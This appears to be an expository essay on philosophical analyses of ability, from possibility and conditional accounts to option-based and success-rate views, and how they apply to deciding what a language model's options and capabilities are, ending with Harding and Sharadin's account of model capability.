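# What counts as an AI system's option when ability is analysed as success over available options

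## Ability, options and how a language model produces output

A theory of ability is an attempt to state what makes it true that someone can do something, whether or not they ever do it. Philosophers have mostly wanted such a theory for debates about free will, and linguists have wanted one to explain the words "can" and "able". Language models are a new and rather awkward case. If a model answers a hard question correctly about once in fifty tries, can it answer the question? It would be odd to say that it can't, since it sometimes gives the right answer. But anyone who relied on it would almost always get a wrong answer, and people do not usually credit a person with an ability on a record like that.

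Some accounts analyse ability in terms of options, which are things a subject could do or adopt. On these accounts, a subject can bring about a result when at least one of its options would bring it about. A person's options are actions, and most people have a fair idea of which actions are open to someone, but nobody has settled what a language model's options are. They might be single fragments of text, complete answers, the instructions a user types, the software around the model or whole rules of behaviour, and what the model counts as able to do depends on which of these is chosen.

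Options entered the theory of ability because two simpler accounts had problems. Those problems matter here because both accounts are also tempting to apply to language models.

### Ability as possibility

The simplest account treats ability as a kind of possibility: S can do X if S's doing X is compatible with certain facts. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, call this the orthodox account and trace it to work by Risto Hilpinen, David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer. Its usual formulation employs possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. The context of a conversation picks out some facts to hold fixed, such as S's build, training and surroundings, and it may also rank the worlds in which those facts hold by some standard. Call the top-ranked worlds, as seen from world w, Best(w). Then:

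"S can do X" is true in w if and only if S does X in at least one world in Best(w).

The possibility analysis is too weak because it requires success in only one possible world. Suppose Jo needs a bullseye to win a game of darts, and her small child Susie begs to take the throw, insisting that she can hit it. Susie rarely hits the board and has never got a dart to stick. But nothing about her arm or the room rules out one lucky throw, so the possibility analysis makes her claim plainly true. Hardly anyone would accept that. Mandelkern and colleagues say only that the claim is not clearly true, and they don't call it plainly false. They also grant that "it can happen that I hit the bullseye" is true, but that sentence is about what might happen and leaves open what Susie is able to do.

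Repairing the analysis by ignoring abnormal worlds would rule out a freak bullseye from Susie, but it would also rule out an ability she plainly has. She speaks English, so she can utter the sentence "The world is everything that is the case". A small child almost never says that, and worlds in which Susie does are at least as abnormal as worlds in which she hits the bullseye. So rarity is the wrong test of ability. This matters for language models, which give almost every particular long text a tiny probability, including texts they produce on request without difficulty.

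*Ability and possibility* (Schwarz 2020) gives an example even closer to a model's situation. Cyril does not know the first ten digits of pi, but he can speak any ten numerals in any order, including the correct sequence. There are therefore possible worlds in which he recites the digits, even holding his voice and vocabulary fixed. Yet "Cyril can recite the first ten digits of pi" sounds false. The argument applies almost unchanged to a model, since a system that can output any string of digits can, in this thin sense, output the correct one.

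Anthony Kenny raised a more formal objection in the 1970s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) sets out step by step. Someone with a face-down pack of cards can pick, on request, a card that is either red or black, but she cannot pick a red card or a black card on request. If ability requires only one suitable world, then "she can pick a red or black card" is true because of a world in which she picks a card of one colour or the other. If that card is red, the same world makes "she can pick a red card" true, and if it is black, the same world makes "she can pick a black card" true. Either way, the analysis implies that she has an ability she lacks. The argument depends on a single world being enough. Mark Brown responded by requiring a whole set of worlds in which the subject succeeds, and later versions of his idea require reliable success across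 nearby worlds.

Schwarz defends the possibility analysis. He thinks "can" has two readings in cases like these. Maisy stands before a safe whose combination, unknown to her, is 448-961-5237. She can open it *effectively*, since she can dial those digits and dialling them opens the safe, but not *transparently*, which would require, roughly, that she could open it simply by deciding to. Schwarz derives both readings from the possibility analysis by letting context restrict what counts as doing X. If accidental openings do not count, Maisy opens the safe in none of the relevant worlds, and "she can open the safe" is false.

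The possibility analysis suits anyone who wants one meaning of "can" to cover people, plants and phones, because it fits sentences like "Hydrangeas can grow here" and "my phone can connect to the WiFi network" well. Its drawback is that it depends mostly on what "accidental" means, so applying it to a language model requires saying when a correct answer is an accident. This would not much trouble Schwarz, because he presents the analysis as a framework for modelling ability claims and does not promise to reduce ability to simpler notions.

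The stronger notion at stake with Susie, Cyril and Maisy is usually called agentive ability. An agent has it when the outcome is within the agent's control, not merely possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the word "ability" only to agents and their actions, and attributes only other kinds of "powers" to objects. Whether a language model is an agent is disputed, so a sceptic can accept that a model can answer a question, but only in the sense of "can" that applies to the phone.

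### Ability as what would happen on trying

What Susie lacks, intuitively, is any assurance that she would hit the bullseye if she went for it. The conditional analysis puts this into a definition: S can do X if S would do X if S tried. The idea goes back to David Hume, and G. E. Moore took it up in 1912. A precise version borrows a device from Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, a function f that takes a supposition and a world and returns the closest world in which the supposition is true:

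"S can do X" is true in w if and only if S does X in the world f(S tries to do X, w).

The two claims about Susie now get different verdicts, as they should. She would utter the odd sentence if she tried, so she can. It is neither clearly true nor clearly false that she would hit the bullseye if she tried, which matches people's reluctance to say either that she can or that she can't. Paolo Santorio built a theory around this reluctance in 2024. On his blog, Schwarz discusses Santorio's example of Ava, a mediocre dart player. "Ava is able to hit the bullseye on her next throw" sounds wrong, and so does its denial.

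In the best-known counterexample to the conditional analysis, someone offers Larry a bowl of red candy, but he has a pathological phobia of red candy and nothing could induce him to take a piece. He seems unable to take one. But the closest world in which he tries is arguably one in which he doesn't have the phobia, and there he takes a candy, so the conditional analysis implies that he is able to. The problem is that the definition covers what would follow from trying, but not whether the subject could try. Keith Lehrer devised the original case in 1968 with himself as the sufferer, and suggested that the candies might remind him of drops of blood.

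Mandelkern and colleagues are not sure that Larry would take a candy if he tried, since he has a phobia. They grant that he would for the sake of argument, and offer other cases that depend less on this judgment. A man in a coma cannot take a walk, yet if he tried to take one he would be conscious, and so he would succeed. John tells Ann that he isn't able to come to dinner because he is going to a movie, and people accept this, though he would get to dinner without trouble if he tried. Larry's case may be doubtful, but these two also show a gap between being able to do something and succeeding if one tried.

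The conditional analysis also fails in the opposite direction, when someone has an ability but the conditional is false. Jones, a skilled golfer, tries an easy shot onto the green and misses. Intuitively, he was able to make it. But because he did try, the closest world in which he tries is the actual one, where he missed, so the conditional analysis implies that he lacked the ability. The same problem arises for any system whose output is partly random. If a model answers correctly in ninety-nine runs out of a hundred, a literal reading of the conditional would deny it the ability on the one run it gets wrong. One could choose a different function f, so that Jones's actual miss no longer counts as the closest case of his trying. Mandelkern and colleagues object that the function would then have nothing to do with what people mean by "if", and the analysis would predict nothing.

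Philosophers introduced options to repair both accounts. S can do X when the option set, meaning all the options relevant to the claim, contains at least one that would lead to X if S tried it. This is the core of what Mandelkern and colleagues call the act conditional analysis. The mere possibility of a bullseye no longer makes Susie able to hit one, because none of her options would clearly produce one. Larry does not count as able to take a candy either, as long as taking one is not among his options.

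### General and specific ability

In all these cases, "ability" is also ambiguous between specific and general ability. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a ball and a racquet has the *specific* ability to serve. Without a racquet and miles from the nearest court, she lacks that ability but keeps the *general* ability, which is the ability to do that kind of thing in normal conditions. This distinction gives the conditional analysis one line of defence in the golfer's case, though not in Larry's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, perhaps Jones had the general ability to make such shots and lacked only the specific ability to make that one.

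"General" ability is a loose term because its meaning depends on which facts the speaker holds fixed, and Schwarz sees an almost open-ended range of choices. He considers Charley, a skilled pianist on an Arctic expedition with no piano. In one good sense, Charley can play the piano. If he breaks an arm, he can still play in that sense, but in another sense he can't. Even a person who has never had a lesson might count as able to play if the question is which instruments they could learn with a disability.

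Philosophers also disagree about whether general ability explains specific ability or the reverse. Some treat specific ability as general ability plus an opportunity. John Maier instead treats general ability as having the specific ability across a range of circumstances. Mandelkern and colleagues also define specific ability first, then get general ability by adding an operator that means roughly "in normal circumstances".

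For a language model, the specific claim is about this question, with this input, on this run, while the general claim is about questions of this kind under normal conditions. People who say what a model can do nearly always mean the general claim, but their evidence comes from particular runs. "Normal conditions" is also much less settled for a model than for a tennis player. Ordinary usage doesn't firmly settle whether a tool for running code is like the player's racquet, which any fair test supplies, or more like a second player who hits the ball for her.

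### How a model produces text

A language model works with *tokens*, units of text that are each a word or part of one, from a fixed vocabulary. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe generation as a loop. The model takes in all the text so far and computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the text. The loop repeats with the longer text until the model produces a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

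The *prompt* is the text that the model receives as input, and the *response* is the complete string of tokens that it returns. If x is the prompt and the response consists of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole response is a product:

Pr(y | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Pr(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a response gets longer. A response of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has an overall probability of about 0.00003, so it is improbable, like Susie's sentence.

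The output also depends on how a token is picked using the probabilities. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt yields the same response each time. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely ones. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw, and as it approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Under plain sampling at an unchanged temperature, a token with a probability of 0.02 appears about once in fifty draws. Under greedy decoding, it appears every time if no other token is as probable, and never if another token is more probable. So two people who run the same model on the same prompt with different settings can see quite different success rates.

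A language model usually runs with other software around it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines scaffolding broadly as additional software that helps AI models and systems perform certain tasks. More narrowly, a *scaffold* (or harness) is the program that manages what text the model receives, gives it tools such as a calculator or a code interpreter, and turns its text into actions. For example, if the model writes a short program, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text the model continues from.

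Finally, a *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability distribution over next outputs to every possible history. A history is all the input and output so far. A model with fixed internal parameters and a fixed decoding procedure implements one policy, because these determine the probability of each next token for any text the model could be given. A policy therefore includes the model's behaviour on prompts that nobody will ever type.

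### The three-digit case

An invented example makes it possible to compare the candidates for options on the same numbers. No real model stands behind it. A model faces questions of a certain kind, each with exactly one correct answer, a number from 000 to 999, and it writes any such number as a single token. Its chance of giving the correct answer depends on the set-up, and the same figures hold for every question of the kind:

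| Set-up | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Guesser that picks uniformly among the thousand numbers | 0.001 |
| Model with a bare prompt that contains only the question | 0.02 |
| Model with a prompt that asks for step-by-step work | 0.60 |
| Model with a code tool | 0.98 |

With the bare prompt, the model's first token is its answer. With the step-by-step prompt, it writes out some working before the answer, and 0.60 is the chance that the final number is correct, averaged over all the workings it might produce. With the code tool, the model writes a program, and a scaffold runs it and returns the result to the model. All the figures for the model assume sampling. The bare-prompt figure is the one from the opening question, a right answer once in fifty tries. This is low but still twenty times the guesser's rate, so luck alone cannot explain it. The steep rise down the table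 exaggerates an effect that occurs in real systems. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that scaffolds raised the average score of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by 0.275.

In the three-digit case, the model counts as able to answer if some option, once adopted, succeeds at least half the time. The threshold of one half is a stipulation. Romy Jaster's "success view" of ability requires an agent to succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to, without fixing the proportion. The three-digit definition also uses the word "adopting" where the philosophers use "trying", and it does not specify who adopts the option. A user can choose the prompt and a developer can supply the code tool, while the model itself may control neither.

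## When an action counts as available, and how many options must succeed

### The act conditional analysis

The act conditional analysis keeps the function f from the conditional analysis and adds an option set. Let O(S, c, w) be the set of actions available to the subject S in the world w, given the context c of the conversation. Then:

"S can do X" is true in w if and only if O(S, c, w) contains an action A such that S does X in the world f(S tries to do A, w).

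S can do X when at least one available action would lead S to do X if S tried it. That action need not be X itself, which Mandelkern and colleagues call the key difference from the older analysis.

If ability is analysed as success over available options, an agent can be able to do something even when trying to do it fails. Suppose the golfer Jones aimed to the left of a tree and a freak gust blew the ball off course, but a ball aimed to the right would have reached the green. If aiming to the right was among his options, he was able to make the shot. Similarly, David is healthy and can obviously breathe normally for the next five minutes. If he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and do it abnormally, but if he worked on a paper instead, he would breathe normally without trying.

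The analysis also explains "cannot but". Ginger cannot but eat another cookie if she would end up eating one whichever available action she tried. So "can" requires only one option with the right result, while "cannot but" requires all of them to have the same result. The older analysis gets "cannot but" wrong. Suppose John is in a lift with only two buttons, and an electrician has swapped their wires, so that "1" leads to the basement and "B" to the ground floor. If John tried not to go to the ground floor, he would press "B" and end up there. The older analysis therefore implies that he cannot but go to the ground floor. By the same reasoning, he also cannot but go to the basement, but he can't be compelled to do both.

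The analysis now depends on what belongs in the option set. Including whatever S would succeed in doing if S tried would make the set far too broad.

### Lizzie and the hundred buttons

Timothy Williamson suggested a case in which Lizzie faces a grid of a hundred buttons and may press only one. Only button seven wins a prize, and she doesn't know which button wins. She can press button seven, and pressing it would win, yet she does not seem able to win the prize.

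Higher stakes make the intuition firmer. A plane is falling, one button on the console turns on the autopilot, and the other ninety-nine ignite the fuel. The crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, and Lizzie calls out "I can!" They would rightly blame her for saying so once they learned that she had no idea which button to press. Mandelkern and colleagues are cautious, as they were about Susie's bullseye, and hold that "Lizzie is able to win the prize" is not determinately true but may not be determinately false either.

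No single option set works for both the claim about the prize and "Lizzie can press button seven". If the set includes pressing button seven, the analysis wrongly makes the claim about the prize true, because Lizzie would succeed in pressing the button and would thereby win. But if that action is always excluded, "Lizzie can press button seven" is no longer true, and the same goes for the other ninety-nine buttons.

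Mandelkern and colleagues therefore let the set of available actions depend on the act named in the sentence. For a claim about doing X, an action is typically available to S if S could reasonably conclude in favour of it, given the goal of doing X or the goal of not doing X. They include the negative goal to get the right results for sentences like "Lizzie can't win". To conclude in favour of an action reasonably, S must, among other things, know that it is a way of doing X, or know that it is a way of not doing X. Mandelkern and colleagues allow that a true belief might be enough.

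When the claim is about winning, the set contains "win the prize", since Lizzie trivially knows that winning is a way of winning. It also contains anything she knows to be a way of not winning, such as leaving the buttons alone. It does not contain "press button seven", because she doesn't know that this would win. If she tried to win, she would press some button, but not necessarily the seventh. When the claim is about pressing button seven, Lizzie knows that pressing button seven is a way of doing so, so the action is in the set and the claim is true.

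The same rule covers Larry and John from the earlier cases. Larry's phobia means he could not reasonably settle on taking a red candy, and John could not reasonably settle on dinner with Ann while he stands by his decision to see a movie. But people can revisit their decisions, which is why it sounds true that John is able to come once Ann replies, "just skip the movie".

A set that shifts in this way raises an obvious puzzle. In Lizzie's situation, pressing button seven is the same as winning, so if she can press it, she ought to be able to win. Mandelkern and colleagues accept this inference as long as the context stays fixed. In a context where "Lizzie is able to win" is not true, "Lizzie can press button seven" is not true either. They say nobody ever notices this, because considering the second sentence changes the goal, and with it the set. As evidence, they offer this argument: Lizzie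 can push the first button, and the second, and so on; one of these is the winner; so she can push the winner, and so she can win. Someone who had denied that she could win might reasonably take that back on hearing this.

This defence is ingenious but hard to test, since it posits false readings that nobody can hear. Regardless of the details, it implies that an option set belongs to a particular ability claim, not to a subject. Nobody could therefore list a language model's options once and work out all of its abilities from that list.

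The rule is also only a rule of thumb. Mandelkern and colleagues note that, in hindsight, whatever someone did nearly always counts as having been available, whether or not it was reasonable. A system that has just given a lucky right answer will therefore tend to look as if it had been able to.

### Subjective and objective readings

A bystander who knows how the grid works might say, "Lizzie can win the prize; she just has to push the seventh button." That also sounds true. Mandelkern and colleagues conclude that availability has two readings, which differ in how they describe the agent's situation. On the subjective reading, which they take to be the default, the description contains only what the agent knows. On the objective reading, it contains all the relevant facts, including that button seven wins. Relative to that description, Lizzie knows that pressing button seven is a way to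 win.

The objective reading asks for more than mere possibility. To show this, they return to the dartboard, where Susie is now playing against Smith, an expert who hardly ever misses from this distance. Neither of them knows that the darts are slightly heavier than usual. It sounds true that Smith is able to hit the bullseye, since he only has to compensate for the weight, but it doesn't sound true that Susie is able to. Yet it can happen that Susie hits the bullseye, just as it can happen that Smith does. The difference is that there is a throw Smith would carry out if he tried, and it would hit, whereas there is no such throw for Susie.

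The contrast between Smith and Susie depends on throwing darts being hard. Pressing a button is easy, so on the objective reading anyone who can press one is able to win Lizzie's prize. Questions with short answers resemble the buttons much more than the darts. In the three-digit case, the guesser can write any number from 000 to 999. If the correct answer is 417, writing 417 succeeds, so on the objective reading the guesser is able to answer this question and every other question of the kind. The same is true of the model with the code tool. The two differ in their information about which number to write, and the objective reading leaves that out.

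### The circularity objection

Two replies to Mandelkern and colleagues argue that availability assumes what it should explain. Both use a case of someone who doesn't know they have a phobia. In *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, Kearl and Wallace describe Mari, whose therapist has misled her into thinking that she has no special aversion to red candy. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, changes Larry's case so that he too is unaware of his phobia. Mari could reasonably conclude in favour of taking a red candy, so on the subjective reading the action is available to her. If it is also true that she would take one if she tried, the analysis implies that she can, even though her phobia prevents her from trying.

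Mandelkern and colleagues could treat Mari as an exception, since they offer reasonableness only as a guide to what is typically available. Kearl and Wallace concede that this guide is a plausible generalisation for a theory of meaning. The objective reading also handles Mari, because her phobia is one of the relevant facts. Kearl and Wallace object that a full description of those facts already includes which *basic actions* she can perform, meaning actions that someone can do without doing anything else first, such as raising an arm or deciding where to have lunch. The analysis explains Jones's ability to make the shot by the fact that he could have tried to aim to the right, but it doesn't explain what his being able to try consists in.

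They also cite actions that seem to involve no trying at all, such as an improv performer's instant response to a partner's suggestion. If we insist that the performer tried without being aware of it, then trying happens in almost any behaviour, and an analysis built on it explains little about agency. This matters for applying the analysis to language models, because a looser notion of trying is easier for a model to satisfy, and we learn less when the model satisfies it.

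Kittle sharpens the objection by arguing that, in the sense of "try" such analyses usually need, trying to do something is just acting, described in a way that leaves open whether one succeeds. Asking "can S try to do A?" therefore repeats the original question, and an analysis that relies on the answer is circular.

Mandelkern and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection. They admit that facts about S's abilities may affect what S could reasonably settle on, but reply that they aim at "elucidation, not reductive analysis". They want to show how ability connects with trying, knowledge and reasonable choice, without defining it in simpler terms. Kearl and Wallace accept this for a theory of what "can" means and object only to using it as a theory of what abilities are. Kittle thinks the reply doesn't help at all. He argues that if availability is a poor account of being able to try,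 the phobia cases are counterexamples again. If it is a good one, it is already an account of being able to act, and the clause about what would happen if S tried adds nothing.

That last step seems too quick. Even if availability settled which buttons Lizzie can press, we would still need the conditional to connect what she does directly with the further results she is able to bring about. The objection is still right that the analysis takes a stock of doable actions as given. This is tolerable for people, since everyone agrees that most people can raise an arm or press a button. It is a serious gap for a language model, because people who disagree about whether its options are tokens, responses or prompts are disagreeing about what belongs in that stock.

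Kittle also objects that many things with abilities cannot try or conclude anything. Mandelkern and colleagues discuss "This elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds", and suggest that someone else does the trying. The lift's operator can load the freight and press "up", and if the operator tried this, the lift would carry the load. Kittle answers that an asteroid heading for the Earth is able to cause a mass extinction even if no action by anyone would bring one about. His example counts against a single analysis for every use of "able", but the suggestion still works for lifts and for a good deal of talk about language models. When a user types a prompt and the model returns the answer, "the model can answer this" is true in the same way as the sentence about the lift, and only the user needs to have any options.

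### Success in enough situations

So far, one successful option has been enough. But abilities also seem to require some reliability, and it isn't obvious where in the analysis that requirement belongs. When the basketball player Stephen Curry faces a difficult three-point shot, people would happily say that he can make it, though he may well miss more such shots than he makes. Mandelkern and colleagues read this as a general claim that, in a suitable proportion of normal situations, there is an available action such that Curry would make the shot if he tried it. That proportion can be fairly low for tasks at which even the best players often fail.

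The success view defines ability in terms of a proportion. In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) defines an agent's *modal success rate* for an action X as P/I, where I is the number of relevant possible situations in which the agent intends to do X, and P is the number of those in which the agent also does it. The agent has the ability to do X if and only if this rate is high enough. Context determines which situations are relevant and how high the rate must be.

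Jaster distinguishes this modal success rate from the agent's *track record*, the proportion of her actual attempts that succeeded. The ability consists in the rate, and the track record is evidence for it. A model's score on a set of test questions is a track record. The figures in the three-digit case are modal success rates, and a short run of questions could easily give a misleading estimate of any of them.

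Jaster's view needs no separate condition of availability to handle a coma patient. If we hold the patient's coma fixed, there are no relevant situations in which she intends to raise her arm, so I is zero, P/I is undefined, and she lacks the ability. The same reasoning covers a phobia that prevents someone from forming the intention. To avoid a regress, Jaster speaks of intending rather than trying. If trying is an action, we need an account of being able to try, and by the formula someone can try if she tries often enough when she tries to try. Jaster argues that intentions are not actions, so the regress doesn't start. This is an advantage over the act conditional analysis, but anyone who applies the view to a language model needs something to play the part of an intention.

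In its basic form, the success view also handles Lizzie's case simply, without changing any set. If she picks a button at random whenever she intends to win, she wins in about one relevant situation in a hundred, which is too few to count as an ability by almost any standard.

Jaster allows for degrees of ability as well. An agent can be better at something because she succeeds in more situations (reliability) or because she performs better when she does (achievement). As a toy model, she writes the overall success rate as

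SR = m × R + n × A

where R is a value for reliability, A is a value for achievement, and m and n are the weights that a given context puts on them. For a question with one correct number, n is zero and only reliability counts. For an essay or a piece of software, both would matter, and two models could change places in a ranking because someone changed the weights.

Whether an agent has an ability depends heavily on which situations count as relevant. Kittle uses an example to challenge appeals to "normal" conditions. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to heavy metal. Marty can do it too, but only while listening to classical music. There are no conditions in which both succeed, and it would be strange to call either kind of music the normal setting for memorising cards. Kittle concludes that the relevant conditions must depend partly on what the speaker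 has in mind. Two language models that need differently worded prompts are in a similar position. A tester who gives both the same wording and calls it normal has made a choice that may favour one of them.

Jaster's book also discusses a rival account that does use options. John Maier explains general ability in terms of specific ability. He holds that an agent has a general ability when she has the option of acting in a suitable proportion of similar circumstances, and he treats having an option as a basic relation. Jaster agrees with him about proportions but objects to his use of options. Maier borrows the notion from the theory of rational choice, and she argues that it is less clear there than he supposes. Wolfgang Schwarz defines an option as something that some change in the agent's intentions would bring about. On this definition, someone with a phobia of spiders has the option of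 touching one, so Maier would have to say that she also has the general ability to touch one. Jaster adds that options are options to *act*, so they cannot explain abilities like the sense of smell. Her main criticism depends on Schwarz's definition, which Maier need not accept. Still, it shows that "option" has no settled meaning that would determine what a language model's options are.

### What happens when an option is divided

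Any view that uses proportions needs a way to measure them, which is difficult when there are infinitely many situations to compare. Jaster considers her own ability to jump, with her muscles held fixed. The length of each of her hairs can vary continuously across the relevant situations, so there are infinitely many in which she intends to jump and infinitely many in which she does jump. Dividing one infinite number by another gives no useful answer. She points out that most recent accounts of ability share this problem, and she looks to measure theory, the branch of mathematics that assigns sizes to infinite sets. Following John Bigelow, one could define the distance between possible worlds by their similarity, then compare the sizes of regions of worlds. She admits that finding the right measure of similarity is difficult, and she would fall back on probabilities if the approach failed.

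A related difficulty with finite sets of options is that the share that succeeds depends on how the options are divided. In the three-digit case, if we count the bare prompt, the step-by-step prompt and the code tool as three options, their success rates are 0.02, 0.60 and 0.98, so two of the three reach the threshold of one half. If we replace the bare prompt with ten versions that differ only in punctuation, and each still succeeds with a probability of 0.02, the share falls to two of twelve, although the model is the same. If we instead divide the step-by-step prompt into ten versions that each succeed with a probability of 0.60, the share rises to eleven of twelve.

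| Option set | Options that succeed at least half the time | Share | At least one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three original options | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Bare prompt split into ten | 2 of 12 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Step-by-step prompt split into ten | 11 of 12 | 0.92 | Yes |

If half of the options must succeed, the model counts as able before the bare prompt is divided but unable afterwards. It counts as able in both cases under the "at least one" rule.

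Under that rule, splitting an option changes the verdict only when the split creates a successful option, which some splits do. Suppose the correct answer is 417, and the system's only option is to write a number picked at random from 410 to 419. This option succeeds with a probability of 0.1, so the system does not count as able to answer. If the option is divided into ten, "write 410", "write 411" and so on, then "write 417" succeeds every time, and the system counts as able. Lizzie's case has the same structure, with "press some button" divided into a hundred options.

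Splits of this kind can only ever make the rule more generous. Suppose a coarse option amounts to a random choice among finer ones, where the i-th finer option has probability wᵢ of being picked and succeeds with probability pᵢ. Then the success rate of the coarse option is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

This is an average, and an average is never higher than the largest number in it, so at least one of the finer options does at least as well as the coarse one. Dividing options can therefore change "unable" to "able", but never "able" to "unable".

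Weighting the options would keep the share of successful ones from changing when an option is split into versions that don't differ in any relevant way. If the ten versions of the bare prompt together get the one third that the original had, the weighted share of successful options stays at two thirds. For a fixed prompt and decoding procedure, a language model assigns a probability to every response it might give, but it doesn't assign probabilities to the prompts that people might send it or the tools that a developer might connect. Someone has to choose those weights, and the choice can determine whether the system counts as having the ability.

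### Four tests for a set of options

The "at least one" rule is the better one for comparing candidates, since it ignores idle splits. Because it is generous, though, it needs limits on what goes into the option set. Four tests supply them:

1. The *performance test*: the subject itself can perform the option.
2. The *information test*: the subject can adopt the option for the goal, on the information it has.
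3. The *accident test*: when the option leads to success, the success is no accident.
4. The *triviality test*: the option set does not make every system able to do everything.

The performance and information tests come from Mandelkern and colleagues, who count only actions available to the subject and, on the subjective reading, only those the subject knows to be a way to the goal. The performance test is stricter than their treatment of the lift, where the operator performs the action. A set of options that fails the performance test may still support a true claim about what a model can do, but that claim will be like the one about the lift.

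The information test is defined in terms of adopting something for a goal, and whether a language model does that is controversial. A rough behavioural version avoids the controversy. A system passes if, had the question been a different one of the same kind with a different answer, it would have taken the option that was right for that question. Lizzie fails this version because she would have been no more likely to press button twelve if it had been the winner.

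The sources for the accident test are more divided. Mandelkern and colleagues leave open whether "can" requires a non-accidental link between the agent and the result, and lean towards thinking that speakers who use the word merely suggest such a link. Mayr and Vetter (2023), in *Adaptive abilities*, require the link for abilities in the full sense. In their example, Anna, an accomplished archer, does everything right, but a gust of wind carries her arrow off the target. Bela, a complete novice, has no idea what he is doing and hits it by coincidence. It seems clear that Anna exercised an ability to hit the target and Bela did not, so success is neither necessary nor sufficient for exercising an ability. Mayr and Vetter add that an ability involves control over *how* one does something as it unfolds, such as shortening a talk when time runs out. They argue that accounts like the act conditional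 analysis and the success view explain only control over *whether* one does it.

The triviality test is new to this report. It generalises the problem with the buttons and applies to a whole option set, whereas the other three tests apply to one option at a time. If "write 417" is an option for anything that can print digits, the guesser can answer every question in the three-digit case, and so can a program that prints random numbers. An ability claim that is true of every system that can print digits gives nobody a reason to ask one of them rather than another.

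## Harding and Sharadin's account: trying, background conditions and probable outputs

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to language models. Roughly, they propose that a model can do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried" (their quotation marks). They assume for convenience that current models are not agents, and they treat trying as a fact about how best to explain a model's output. Their main definition does not use available actions. They introduce these only to handle one awkward case, and they state directly in a footnote which actions are available to a language model.

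### Queries and background conditions

Testing whether a model can do X requires deciding what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify it with its architecture and parameters, which together fix a score for every possible next token. Everything else that affects the output, including the decoding procedure and the wording of the prompt, belongs to the *background conditions*. The test also needs *queries*, which are occasions for doing X, and a *success condition* for each one. If X is adding two-digit numbers, one query is the pair 23 and 34, and the model succeeds on it by answering 57. Different prompts can put the same query to the model, such as "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", and the choice between them is a choice of background conditions.

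Harding and Sharadin start from a version of the possibility analysis, which they take to be how machine learning researchers usually think about capability. On this version, a model can do X if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably does X across queries. One lucky answer is therefore not enough. A model can also have an ability that it fails to show in a bad set-up, just as Kevin, their invented vase expert, can tell Ming vases from forgeries even if he fails to in a badly lit room. Cognitive scientists call this the distinction between competence and performance, and either can occur without the other. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who knows the material but fails through anxiety and one who passes by cheating.

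The possibility analysis has trouble with success achieved by cheating. Kevin could label every vase correctly by memorising the labels, or by sorting the vases by condition if the forgeries happened to be the shabby ones. Harding and Sharadin cite a real example, the language model BERT, which did well on standard tests of whether some premises entail a conclusion. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues traced most of its success to three simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples on which the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

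Harding and Sharadin's own definition, the *conditional analysis of model abilities*, adds a condition to exclude such cases:

M can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions B in which, across queries, M reliably does X when its output is best explained by its being directed at X.

They call an output trying when it is best explained in this way. Some researchers who design evaluations have taken up the idea. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses both the definition and the distinction between competence and performance.

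### The behavioural test for trying

Harding and Sharadin offer a test for whether an output is directed at X. The output should change when the tester alters the input in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when the alteration doesn't matter to X. Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, but not when the tester only rewords the question.

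Suppose the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model again writes 57, the correct answer. But it would presumably have written 57 for 24 + 34 too, so the output was not directed at adding. A better explanation is that the model was repeating the number the user requested, which the tester can check by changing that number. Harding and Sharadin also consider a prompt that tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question. If the model writes 57, the answer fails the test because a trivial change to the prompt, such as replacing "+" with "plus", would probably produce a different number.

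A model can try to add and fail. If it always gave a sum one too high, it would pass the test for trying to add, and its wrong answers would be evidence that it can't add. An output unrelated to adding would not be evidence about whether it can add.

Taken literally, the test gets some easy cases wrong. If the question changes from 23 + 34 to 24 + 33, a model that adds should still answer 57. Meanwhile, a model that multiplied the two numbers would pass the test for adding, since its answer of 782 would change if 24 replaced 23 and stay the same if the question were reworded. Harding and Sharadin don't want multiplying to count as trying to add, and they say that the tester must look for changes that would affect the output differently depending on whether the model was doing X or one of its rivals. Changing the question to 24 + 33 does this, because the sum stays at 57 while the product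 rises to 792. So the output has to vary in the way that doing X would require, not just whenever the numbers change.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test can't distinguish two abilities that always produce the same behaviour. It also needs changes that make no difference to X, but for some abilities, such as translation, nearly any change to the text matters. They expect that testers will sometimes have to look inside the model to find out what its output was directed at.

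### Throwing away the non-attempts

To apply the definition, Harding and Sharadin have the tester generate many queries, run them under several sets of background conditions and apply a test for trying, fixed in advance, to each output. The tester discards every output that was not an attempt. The model can do X if it reliably succeeds in the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions, and otherwise it can't.

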